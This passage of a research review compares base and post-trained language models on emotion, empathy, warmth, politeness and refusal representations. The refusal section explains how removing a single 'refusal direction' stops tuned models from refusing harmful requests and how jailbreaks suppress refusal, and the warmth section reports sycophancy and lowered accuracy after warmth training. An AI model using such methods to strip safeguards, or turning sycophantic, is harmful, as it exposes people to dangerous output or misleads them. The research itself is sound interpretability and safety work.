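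A second reservation is that the valence axis may be stable partly because the stories' words themselves carry valence. Hollowell built another set of vectors by averaging each story's raw word vectors, before any layer had run. Their main axis already correlated with the valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 in all six models, with almost no difference between base and tuned. For arousal, the correlation at the word vectors was only 0.13 to 0.18, so the layers must compute most of it. Arousal is also the axis that weakened after tuning at every model size.

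Van der Ben and colleagues' results suggest caution about arousal, because its correlation varied with which model wrote the stories. Valence replicated well in both of their models, with peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma 4, close to Claude's 0.81. The arousal correlation reached 0.45 on stories written by Gemma but no more than about 0.21 on stories written by Apertus, whichever model processed them. Hollowell gave every model the same stories, so the choice of stories cannot have created the difference between base and tuned models, but it could have changed the size of that difference.

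Their two models also represent valence at different depths. In Apertus it is nearly absent from the first half of the network and then rises steeply, while in Gemma 4 it peaks before the middle and then fades. Neither comparison includes a base model, so it is unclear whether post-training is the reason. But these profiles show how a study that measures only one layer could mistake a computation that has moved to another layer for one that has weakened.

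### Changes by depth

Hollowell did look at every layer. At each one, Hollowell correlated the base model's table of similarities with the tuned model's and took one minus the correlation as the amount of change. The averages over each third of the network are:

| Gemma 2 size | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| 9B | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
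| 27B | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| 27B without its last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |

The change grows with depth at all three sizes, as it did in Claude and as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But at 27B, the late rise comes entirely from the last two of the 46 layers. The change is 0.0056 just before them, then jumps to 0.0882 and 0.1755. Excluding those two layers, the last third of the network changed least.

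The jump comes mostly from an odd change in the last layers of the 27B base model, where the arrangement of emotions differs from that in its other late layers and the valence correlation falls by 0.24. In the tuned model, the arrangement stays nearly the same to the end. Hollowell extracted the base model's vectors again with two different seeds and found the same change each time. Final layers specialize in producing the next token, so a base model might plausibly lose emotional structure there that a tuned model keeps, but Hollowell does not settle on a cause.

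The geometry shows how emotions relate to one another, but not how strongly each is active. To measure activation, Hollowell followed the Claude study more closely and applied the tuned model's vectors to both versions of each size as they processed 500 neutral dialogues. The average size of the shifts between versions did not grow steadily with depth. It was lowest in the late third of the layers at 2B and in the middle third at 27B, and it was not lowest in the early third at any size.

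Hollowell then correlated the 171 shifts at each layer with those at every other layer and searched for the point that best divided the network in two. Average correlations between layers on the same side were 0.53 to 0.65, while correlations across the divide were close to zero (−0.09 to +0.14). The late shifts concern different emotions from the early ones, so they look like separate changes rather than one early change carried upward by the residual stream. However, this analysis cannot exclude the possibility that later layers re-encoded the early change along other directions.

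Any search for a best divide will find some difference between the two sides, so Hollowell repeated the search 2,000 times with the layers shuffled. Only one shuffle, at the 2B size, gave as large a difference as the real data. The location of the divide means little, since it fell at layer 23 of 26 in the 2B models and layer 16 of 46 in the 27B models.

### Guilt, spite and the comparison with Claude

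A few emotions can change a lot even when the average change is small. Hollowell aligned the valence and arousal axes of each base model with those of its tuned version and measured how far each emotion had moved. "Regretful" was among the five most displaced emotions at every size, "guilty" among the top six and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. The rankings at 2B and 27B correlated at 0.81. At 27B, "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved even further, but they did not move the most at the smaller sizes. The group of emotions that includes "compassionate", "kind" and "loving" was never the most displaced.

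Two tests by Hollowell did not establish that tuning acts on moral emotions in particular. The first used a list of self-conscious moral emotions fixed in advance and found no detectable effect, but only seven emotions on the list entered the analysis, so it could have missed a large effect. For the second, Hollowell used 12 new scenarios and predicted that tuning would lower the 27B model's readings for "regretful", "remorseful", "guilty", "self-critical" and "reflective". All five fell, but the combined result for the three guilt-related emotions was p = 0.056, and Hollowell counted the prediction as failed.

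The shifts in activation agree less across model sizes than the displacements do, with a correlation of only 0.23 between 2B and 27B. On neutral dialogues, the ten emotions that tuning lowered most at 27B included "guilty", "sorry" and "sympathetic", while the ten it raised most included "docile", "indifferent" and "anxious".

Hollowell's results show little sign of Claude's pattern. The correlation between Hollowell's shifts and those published for Claude was −0.24 in the 2B models, +0.23 at 9B and +0.03 at 27B. "Spiteful", which fell the most in Claude, rose in Gemma 2 2B. "Reflective" was among the three largest increases in Claude but among the largest decreases in Gemma 2 27B. These mismatches do not prove that Anthropic's training is unusual, because the measurements differed. The Claude figures were taken at the colon before the reply, on prompts that include distressed and hostile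 users, whereas Hollowell averaged over the tokens of neutral dialogues.

### Detecting emotion and naming it

The vectors in these studies come from stories about a known emotion. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) separated whether a model detects that such a text is emotional from whether it identifies the emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short emotional scenes without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Another 96 scenes on the same topics were neutral. Keeman tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

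Probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models, and they reached this level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Vivid writing does not explain the result, since the probe in the tuned Llama 1B classified none of 24 equally detailed but unemotional descriptions as emotional. Post-training was not needed for this ability, but the scores were too close to the maximum to show whether it brought any improvement.

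Telling eight emotions apart was harder, and tuning did not help. On the scenes without emotion words, the probes' AUC fell from 0.954 in the base model to 0.933 in the tuned model for Llama 1B, from 0.988 to 0.981 for Llama 8B, and from 0.989 to 0.987 for Gemma. The confidence intervals for the base and tuned versions of each model overlap.

Keeman used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. Patching states from a text with emotion words into a scene without them succeeded in 7 of 8 pairs with the same emotion and in all 17 pairs with different emotions. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that a text is emotional, while the model computes the particular emotion from the scene itself.

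That conclusion is shaky because the samples are small and Keeman describes success inconsistently. Keeman defines it as a shift toward the emotion of the source text, but explains the 17 successes by saying that the model then reads the target text's own emotion correctly. If the definition is right, the patch transferred a particular emotion, which is the opposite of what Keeman concludes. The experiment also provides little evidence about tuning, because Keeman reports that the pattern held in all six models but tabulates results for only one model from each pair.

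Keeman compared the models more directly by disabling one attention or feed-forward block at a time and counting how often accuracy on the scenes fell by more than 20%. In Llama 1B, accuracy fell by that much for 17 of 32 blocks in the base model and 26 in the tuned one. The count rose from 2 to 5 in Llama 8B and fell from 2 to 0 in Gemma. Tuning may have made the Llama models depend on more components for this task, but the 20% threshold is arbitrary, and the counts do not show that any computation moved.

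The two families also grouped the texts differently. In Llama 8B, the base model's states clustered by whether a text contained emotion words, and the tuned model's clustered by emotion. Gemma 2 9B showed the reverse pattern. Hollowell found almost no change in the same Gemma pair, which seems to contradict Keeman's result, but the two studies used different methods. Hollowell averaged 1,200 stories per emotion at one layer, whereas Keeman compared individual texts at the layer where each model's probe worked best. Part of the difference Keeman found between base and tuned models may therefore come from comparing different layers. The clusters were also weak, and none of Keeman's 48 tests for grouping by emotion across topics remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

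### Distances between emotions in Llama and OLMo

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, asked whether language models arrange emotions the same way for artificial sentences as for text written by people. They rewrote neutral sentences in different emotions, extracted the main emotional directions, and compared them with the models' internal states for eight datasets in five languages, including Reddit comments, news headlines and old German plays. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2.

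In Llama, an emotion's direction in the artificial sentences became more similar on average to its direction in human-written English after tuning, with the cosine rising from 0.84 to 0.93. But the distances mostly matched less well. Llama's distances in the human-written English text averaged 0.97 times those in the artificial sentences before tuning and only 0.78 times after. In the tuned OLMo model, distortion was so high in about half the layers that Reichman and colleagues reported the share of affected layers instead of an average. However, Llama's distances in other languages came slightly closer to the ideal ratio of 1 after tuning, and another measure of mismatch fell in OLMo.

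An emotion can therefore keep a recognizable direction while its distances to neighboring emotions change. These figures compare human-written with artificial text inside a single model, so they don't measure how much tuning distorted the base model's space.

Reichman and colleagues compared the order of the emotions along the first three axes in base and tuned Llama. The orders correlated at 0.73, 0.82 and 0.81, so tuning largely preserved them. But the base OLMo model, which another organization trained, matched base Llama about as well (0.75, 0.86 and 0.77). With only nine categories, such agreement could come from an ordering of emotions that most language models learn, so it is weak evidence that tuned Llama kept its base model's own directions.

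### Representing an emotion and responding to one

The open-model studies suggest that models learn most of their representation of emotion in text during pretraining. Base models detect emotion in text without emotion words, distinguish between kinds of emotion, and arrange them by pleasantness. In most model families, tuning changes this arrangement only a little. Tuning is very unlikely to replace the whole representation in models of ordinary size, but it could still rotate the representations of all emotions together or change those of a few.

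These studies don't establish how a model uses its emotion representations when a user is upset. Hollowell didn't measure outputs or steer the models. Keeman asked models to name an emotion, and Reichman and colleagues mainly tested steering by checking whether a model would label a text with the chosen emotion. Tuning can change a model's response to grief from continuing the story to offering condolences, even if the model recognizes grief equally well before and after.

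Post-training can also make models behave differently even when their base versions behave alike. In the earlier replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell cites research that found similar tendencies to express distress in base Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models, but an amplified tendency in tuned Gemma. This finding concerns distress in a model's own text, which is different from empathy for a user.

The Gemma 2 comparison is also likely to miss a change in how a model responds to a user's emotion. Its stories are about characters, so its vectors do not separate the user's emotion from the emotion of the reply, unlike the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors in Claude. The models also read plain text, without the template tokens at which a tuned model prepares its answer. Tuning could teach a model to meet a user's fear with calm without changing the position of either emotion in the geometry.

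An experiment on responses would have to steer both the base and tuned versions of a model and compare what they write. Hollowell has proposed only the base-model half, steering the base 27B model with each of the 171 vectors to see whether the emotion in its text changes. Adding the same vectors to the tuned model, with a distressed user in the prompt, would test whether post-training changed how a represented emotion affects the reply.

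## Empathy, warmth and politeness as directions in tuned models

Several research groups have steered tuned models toward empathy or warmth and measured how the replies change. These experiments show something about how a tuned model internally represents its stance toward its user, but almost none includes a base model, so they cannot show where that representation came from.

### Putting a person before the task

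In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) looked for a direction for "empathy-in-action", the willingness to meet someone's need even if doing so interferes with a requested goal. The scenarios come from a benchmark of five games. In one, the player has to collect coins and sees someone being harassed.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about these scenarios. They wrote one text in each pair with system-prompt instructions to be compassionate even where that conflicts with efficiency, and the other with instructions to be efficient and treat everything in the scenario as a variable to optimize. Cadile ran the texts through three smaller chat models, averaged the states over each text and computed a difference-of-means direction from 35 of the pairs. On the other 15 pairs, the direction at the best layer separated the two kinds of text with an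 AUC of 1.00 in Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B and 0.996 in Dolphin Llama 3.1 8B, an "uncensored" model.

The test was probably too easy. As a control, Cadile scored the texts with 100 random directions in Phi-3. Their AUROC averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the two groups of texts did not differ, the standard deviation would be about 0.11 with 15 texts in each group. So even random directions often partly separated the groups, which suggests that the texts differ in many ways besides empathy. Removing 41 empathy-related words left the empathy direction's AUROC at 1.00, but one text in each pair still describes helping someone and the other describes finishing a job.

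Cadile also had people rate 12 replies by Phi-3 for empathy. Scores from Phi-3's direction correlated with these ratings (r = 0.71), but scores from Qwen's and Dolphin's directions on the same replies did not agree with those from Phi-3's (r = −0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this disagreement to each model representing empathy in its own coordinate system. But the three models' states contain 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers, so each direction can only have been applied to its own model's states. Mismatched coordinates therefore could not have caused the disagreement. More likely, some of the directions capture the contrast between two sets of instructions, which transfers poorly to ordinary replies. Cadile suggests that the Phi-3 direction may measure a lack of task focus more than the presence of empathy.

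Steering succeeded 65.3% of the time in Qwen and 61.7% in Phi-3, and nearly all of the text stayed coherent. In Dolphin, steering toward empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time, but steering away from it produced empty replies or strings such as "move move move". Cadile infers that safety training may make a model more robust to steering.

However, the steering strengths were not comparable between models. Cadile used the same values of α across models, up to ±20 in Qwen and ±10 in Dolphin. The gap between the average scores of empathic and task-focused texts was 12.34 at layer 16 in Qwen but only 0.99 at layer 12 in Dolphin. An α of 10 is therefore smaller than the gap in Qwen but about ten times the gap in Dolphin. This could explain why Dolphin's output broke down, but not why it held up better when steered toward empathy than away from it.

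### An uncensored model is still a tuned model

Because Dolphin's AUROC matches that of the other two models, Cadile concludes that the encoding of empathy "emerges independent of safety training". But Dolphin is also a post-trained chat assistant, which its developers trained to drop the usual guardrails. The comparison suggests that a model does not need refusal training to tell these texts apart, but it does not separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned from example dialogues.

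The conclusion may still be right. Keeman's probes distinguished emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in base models, so probes on a base model would probably do well on Cadile's texts too. But another near-perfect score would not show whether post-training had changed the direction. Testing that would require fitting a direction separately in base Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version and Dolphin, which all derive from the same weights, and comparing the results.

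### Three kinds of empathic reply

Cadile treated empathy as a single direction. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits it into three using EPITOME, a scheme for coding replies in online peer support. An emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern, an interpretation shows understanding of the person's situation, and an exploration asks about it. A reply gets a score from 0 to 2 on each.

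For each mechanism, Ha and colleagues took 100 posts with replies that scored 1 or 2 and 100 with replies that scored 0. They ran the posts and replies through the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B and computed a difference-of-means vector from the states at the last token of the reply. They added these vectors at various layers while the models answered 200 posts. At layer 15, every vector raised the score for its own mechanism in every model.

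The vectors for emotional reactions and explorations were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. The interpretation vector pointed partly away from both, with cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 for emotional reactions and −0.45 to −0.53 for explorations.

Much of this opposition seems to come from the examples used to build the vectors. If people who interpret a stranger's situation tend to ask fewer questions, an interpretation vector will also reflect the absence of questions. Ha and colleagues tested this in Llama by choosing high and low groups that matched on the other two mechanisms. The cosine between interpretation and emotional reaction moved from −0.395 to −0.124, and the cosine between interpretation and exploration moved from −0.406 to −0.137.

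Steering one mechanism also affected another. Adding the exploration vector in Llama raised exploration by 0.57 but lowered emotional reaction by 0.225, although the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions take up space in the reply that would otherwise go to sympathy.

They then removed from each vector the part that lies along the other two. In Llama, steering with these reduced vectors preserved the effect on emotional reaction, 84% of the effect on exploration and half of the effect on interpretation. Oddly, the negative cosines became positive, for example from −0.29 to +0.29, but this follows from the arithmetic. Take two vectors a and b of length 1 with cosine c. Subtracting from each its part along the other gives a − cb and b − ca, and

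(a − cb) · (b − ca) = −c(1 − c²).

Each new vector has length √(1 − c²), so their cosine is −c. The formula for three vectors is longer, but it gives the reported values. The change of sign is therefore not evidence of anything about the model.

Scoring the replies is a larger problem. Ha and colleagues used classifiers trained on human EPITOME ratings and, as a check, gave GPT-5-mini the same replies and scoring instructions. The table shows average scores without steering and the change after adding each vector once (α = 1).

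| Vector and score | Model | Classifier, unsteered | Change | GPT-5-mini, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Llama | 0.860 | +0.080 | 1.670 | +0.135 |
| Emotional reaction | Qwen | 1.135 | +0.100 | 1.690 | +0.135 |
| Emotional reaction | Mistral | 1.030 | +0.120 | 1.600 | +0.225 |
| Exploration | Llama | 0.150 | +0.570 | 1.150 | +0.270 |
| Exploration | Qwen | 0.320 | +0.120 | 1.030 | +0.105 |
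| Exploration | Mistral | 0.020 | +0.050 | 0.900 | +0.075 |
| Interpretation | Llama | 0.460 | +0.320 | 1.875 | +0.030 |
| Interpretation | Qwen | 0.160 | +0.160 | 1.775 | −0.060 |
| Interpretation | Mistral | 0.240 | +0.350 | 1.750 | +0.085 |

Scores from the classifier and GPT-5-mini both indicate that the vectors for emotional reaction and exploration work. The scores differ for the interpretation vector, partly because GPT-5-mini rated the unsteered replies so high that their scores had little room to rise. At twice the steering strength, Mistral's interpretation score rose by 1.36 with the classifier and by 0.15 with GPT-5-mini.

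One published reply suggests that the classifier can score replies too highly. A user had written about lying on the grass on the way home and recommended time away from electronics. The steered model agreed completely and praised the calming effects of nature. The classifier gave this reply an interpretation score of 2, up from 0 without steering, although the reply shows little understanding of the user.

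Prompting raised the emotional reaction score more than steering did. When Ha and colleagues told Llama to acknowledge the user's feelings warmly and compassionately, the score rose from 0.94 to 1.39, while adding the vector raised it by only 0.08. The prompt was no more selective than steering, since the interpretation and exploration scores both fell. They also told the model to reflect the user's situation, show understanding and ask one open question, which raised exploration from 0.12 to 1.22 and left interpretation almost unchanged.

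The prompting runs used each model's chat template, whereas the steering runs used plain text. Without any instruction or steering, emotional reaction was higher with the template than with plain text in all three models: 0.94 versus 0.86 in Llama, 1.37 versus 1.14 in Qwen and 1.47 versus 1.03 in Mistral. In Mistral, this difference is almost three times the largest gain from the emotional-reaction vector. Templates can also insert default text, which may contribute to the difference. Still, some of a tuned model's sympathy seems to depend on being addressed as an assistant, and steering on plain text would miss that part.

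### Training for warmth

Developers can also train for warmth directly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

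The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. General knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, except that the 8B Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

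The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, which suggests that warmth and refusal can change separately. However, Cheung and Yang report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that warmth fine-tuning makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output, and they ask whether the way the training data were built causes this.

To check whether any fine-tuning would cause the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently below the warm models'. GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim,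 Hafner and Rocher, 2025). This strengthens the control, because most factual errors the warm rewriting introduced would have carried over to the cold data. But the cold answers were also more direct, so the two sets differ in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute these declines to the training data rather than to warmth. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, once with the original answers and once with warm versions. If warmth were the cause, training on the original answers should have done little harm. The table gives the change from each starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

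| Test | Llama 3.1, original / warm | Qwen3, original / warm | DeepSeek-R1, original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −0.02 / −0.06 | −0.05 / −0.09 | −0.14 / −0.05 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.09 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.06 | −0.03 / −0.02 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.02 / −0.03 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.09 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −0.16 / −0.08 | +0.32 / +0.34 | −0.26 / −0.11 |

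Training on the original answers lowered test performance about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long, general conversations used for training and the short test questions. They found much smaller drops after training on 4,803 examples that were more like the tests.

However, their results do not rule out warmth as a cause of lower honesty. In the second experiment, they gave every answer a warm tone in one version and matched the tone to the subject in another. The uniformly warm version lowered honesty in all three models, by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. With matched tones, honesty fell by 0.08 in Llama and 0.06 in DeepSeek, and rose by 0.20 in Qwen. The matched version used a firm tone for examples about sycophancy, which may have changed what those answers claimed as well as how they sounded.

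The main text of their paper doesn't discuss the cold-trained models, which are the strongest evidence against their view. Both sets of control results may be right, because they cover different models. Shi and colleagues used small models and nearly ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models, and the only model in their data to lose general knowledge was the smallest. Fine-tuning on mismatched conversations probably causes much of the loss in small models, while warmth itself probably adds to the loss in larger ones.

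### Separating warmth from agreement

All of these models had already gone through post-training, and neither side of the dispute examined their internals. One possible mechanism is that warmth and agreement lie along similar directions, so training for one also raises the other. Steering Claude with the "loving" vector increased both warmth and agreement.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested whether they could separate the two traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed a vector for each trait and found that the vectors pointed in similar directions. To reduce interference, they expressed each state in coordinates with the two vectors as axes, so that they could set one trait's coordinate without changing the other's.

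| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, simple addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, separate coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy cut warmth by more than half. Using the new coordinates recovered some of the loss, but the model remained much less warm than without steering. Changing the coordinates alone therefore separates the traits only partly, perhaps because the examples of sycophancy were also warm, or because later layers use the two traits together. Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already at 85%, so this model is a poor test of whether warmth causes agreement.

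### Warmth from a single neuron

A direction usually involves thousands of neurons. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, asked whether a single neuron would be enough. They gave Qwen3.5 4B the role of Sam, a person texting a friend, and wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. When the friend asks to meet again soon, for example, Sam is busy in the guarded reply and proposes tomorrow in the eager one. They ranked the feed-forward neurons by how differently each contributed to the two kinds of reply, tested several and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

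The researchers increased this neuron's activation until it added a vector 30% as long as a typical state. Three language models then rated how distant Sam's replies were, from 1 to 5. Depending on the rater, the average rose from 1.1–1.2 to 2.6–3.0. An equally strong push on three random neurons in the same layer gave averages of 1.2 to 2.0. When they reversed the push between messages, the replies changed in the intended direction at 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. Human reviewers judged many pairs of replies about equally distant, but when they saw a difference, they tended to find the steered reply more distant.

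The effect depended heavily on the role. On ordinary assistant tasks without the Sam prompt, the same push lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06. When the model was playing Sam, the push sometimes made it avoid answering. Asked for 9 times 6, Sam replied, "Who cares about math". The neuron may therefore control something broader than warmth, such as willingness to engage.

The result also doesn't show that the model normally stores warmth in this neuron. The researchers chose it from nearly 300,000 for its contrast between guarded and eager replies, so comparing it with random neurons is a lenient test. Comparing it with other high-contrast neurons would have been stricter. Because a neuron keeps its place in the network during post-training, researchers could run a simple test of relocation by pushing the same neuron in the base model to see whether it already affected warmth there.

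### Politeness

The evidence on politeness comes from a model without post-training. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each internal state from a few of the many features it has learned. They found the features that were active more often in polite than in impolite text, or the reverse, and amplified them at layer 6 while GPT-2 continued a polite or impolite opening.

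Steering raised the share of impolite continuations after polite openings from 4.8% to 52.4%, and the share of polite continuations after impolite openings from 5.0% to 26.6%. Fully fine-tuning GPT-2 reached only 8.1% and 19.4%. At this strength, steering also made the text less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, was 34.8, compared with 15.4 at a third of the strength. A language model judged politeness, and it may have counted some garbled text as rude.

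A small base model can therefore contain features that make its text more or less polite. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the politeness experiment in a tuned model, and none of the work on empathy and warmth compares politeness before and after post-training. So there is very little evidence on whether post-training changes where the model represents politeness, strengthens the existing representation or changes how the rest of the model uses it.

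## Refusal: a direction that differs between base and tuned models

Researchers have compared base and tuned models more directly on refusal than on empathy, politeness or agreement. They have computed a refusal direction separately in each version of a model and tested whether it works in the other.

These tests build on a finding about tuned models alone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a single direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it from the model's internal states stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

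The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of these interventions. Arditi and colleagues left open what it represents, because the harmful and harmless requests used to find it differ in danger as well as in whether the model refuses them. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) suppress refusal even though the model's states still mark the request as harmful. Post-training could therefore leave a model's recognition of harm unchanged and alter only its response.

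### Truthfulness and refusal in the same models

Du and colleagues compared how truthfulness and refusal directions carry over from base to tuned models. For truthfulness, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed a difference-of-means direction from true and false statements and used it to probe and steer the models. They always tested the direction on a set of statements they had not used to build it.

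The base model's truthfulness direction worked about as well in the tuned models as their own. On the internal states of Llama Instruct, Meta's tuned version of Llama, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate than Instruct's own probe to 3.8 points more accurate, depending on the set of statements. Du and colleagues also steered Instruct with each direction to switch its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04.

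For refusal, they also tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the most effective one for each model. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned versions, Instruct and a model trained with SFT only. The table shows the results of applying each direction to Instruct, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts.

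| Direction used on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's truthfulness direction still works in the tuned model, so the low cosine for refusal can't be explained by post-training scrambling the network's coordinates so that no base-model direction works. The difference must be more specific to refusal or to how the researchers measured it.

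The researchers measured truthfulness and refusal differently. For truthfulness, they gave both models the same plain text and took the direction at the same layer and token position. For refusal, they gave the tuned models prompts in their official chat templates and gave base Llama prompts in a plain layout with the labels "User" and "Assistant". They took the three Llama directions from the same layer but from three different token positions, which can give different directions even within one model.

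In Gemma and Qwen, the researchers took the directions for both the base and tuned versions from the last token of the prompt. Tuned Gemma still refused 87% of harmful requests after they removed the base model's direction, but none after they removed its own. In tuned Qwen, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing its own. Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failed transfer, mainly because of the other test, in which adding the base direction made the model refuse only 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% when they added its own.

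The effect of removing a vector depends only on its direction, while the effect of adding it also depends on its length. A base model that distinguishes weakly between harmful and harmless requests will yield a short vector, so adding it may have too little effect even if it points the right way. Removal is therefore the better test of whether the direction has changed. By that test, the refusal direction changed in Llama and Gemma but not much in Qwen.

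The base Llama vector may not even be a refusal direction. Removing it from the base model lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. It may mostly capture other differences between the two sets of instructions, such as their topics. If so, its low cosine similarity with the tuned model's direction is weak evidence about refusal.

Contrary to the general pattern, adding the base direction to the SFT version of Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT made the model prone to refuse and that DPO later reduced this tendency in Instruct. But the SFT model comes from the separate Tülu 3 project, and Instruct was not trained from it, so any difference between the two training recipes could be responsible.

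### Base models that already refuse

Base models refuse some harmful instructions even without post-training, so they may already have a refusal direction to compare with that of tuned models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the tuned versions refused 90%. Both refused only about 3% of harmless instructions.

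In Qwen and Gemma, the tuned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Adding it made the base model refuse more often, and removing it eliminated most of the base model's own refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had reinforced an existing mechanism, which would count as re-weighting. Du and colleagues studied the same two pairs of base and tuned models but concluded that post-training changes the direction.

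Kissane and colleagues based their conclusion on moving the tuned model's refusal direction into the base model, while Du and colleagues based theirs on moving the base model's direction into the tuned one. Both results can be true, even if post-training only re-weights what the base model already contained.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the later layers of both models turn the first into a refusal. The second tracks the topic and doesn't affect refusal. In the base model, harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (0.2, 1) on average, and in the tuned model by (2, 0.2). The cosine between these two directions is only 0.29, even though each number has the same role in both models.

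Removing the base model's direction from the tuned model lowers the difference in the first number only from 2 to about 1.9, so the tuned model keeps refusing. Adding it instead raises the first number by 0.2, a tenth of what a harmful request normally adds. But removing the tuned model's direction from the base model lowers the difference in the first number from 0.2 to about −0.1, which removes the signal for refusal. A researcher would see a low cosine between the two directions, a failed transfer from base to tuned and a successful one from tuned to base, as in Gemma.

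This explanation is less convincing for LLaMA 1. Removing a refusal direction hardly changed how often the base model refused, whether the direction came from the base model or from Vicuna, a chat model built on it. Vicuna stopped refusing when the researchers removed its own direction, but not when they removed the base model's. The base model's refusals were also short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Steering the base model with its own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it does not understand or cannot help.

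Unlike the other two models, LLaMA 1 was trained on web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 could have learned an assistant's refusals from chatbot transcripts during pretraining, which would leave less for post-training to change. Kissane and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that LLaMA 1 is less capable. The discussion under *Base LLMs Refuse Too* adds a result for Pythia 12B, which was also trained on older text. It refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them with a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those were incompetent refusals.

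Chatbot transcripts therefore cannot fully explain why base models refuse, but they probably affect how closely those refusals resemble a tuned model's. Some commenters questioned whether newer base models should be called that, because developers now filter pretraining text for safety or mix instructions into it. If some assistant training has already happened in pretraining, comparing base and tuned versions will understate its effect.

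Arditi and colleagues had also found signs of the tuned model's refusal direction in base models, whose states already varied along it. This fits the view that models learn to represent harm during pretraining and that post-training connects this representation to refusal. Post-training would then change the representation's readout, which could also make the two models' refusal directions differ in the layers after that change.

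### Several directions for one behavior

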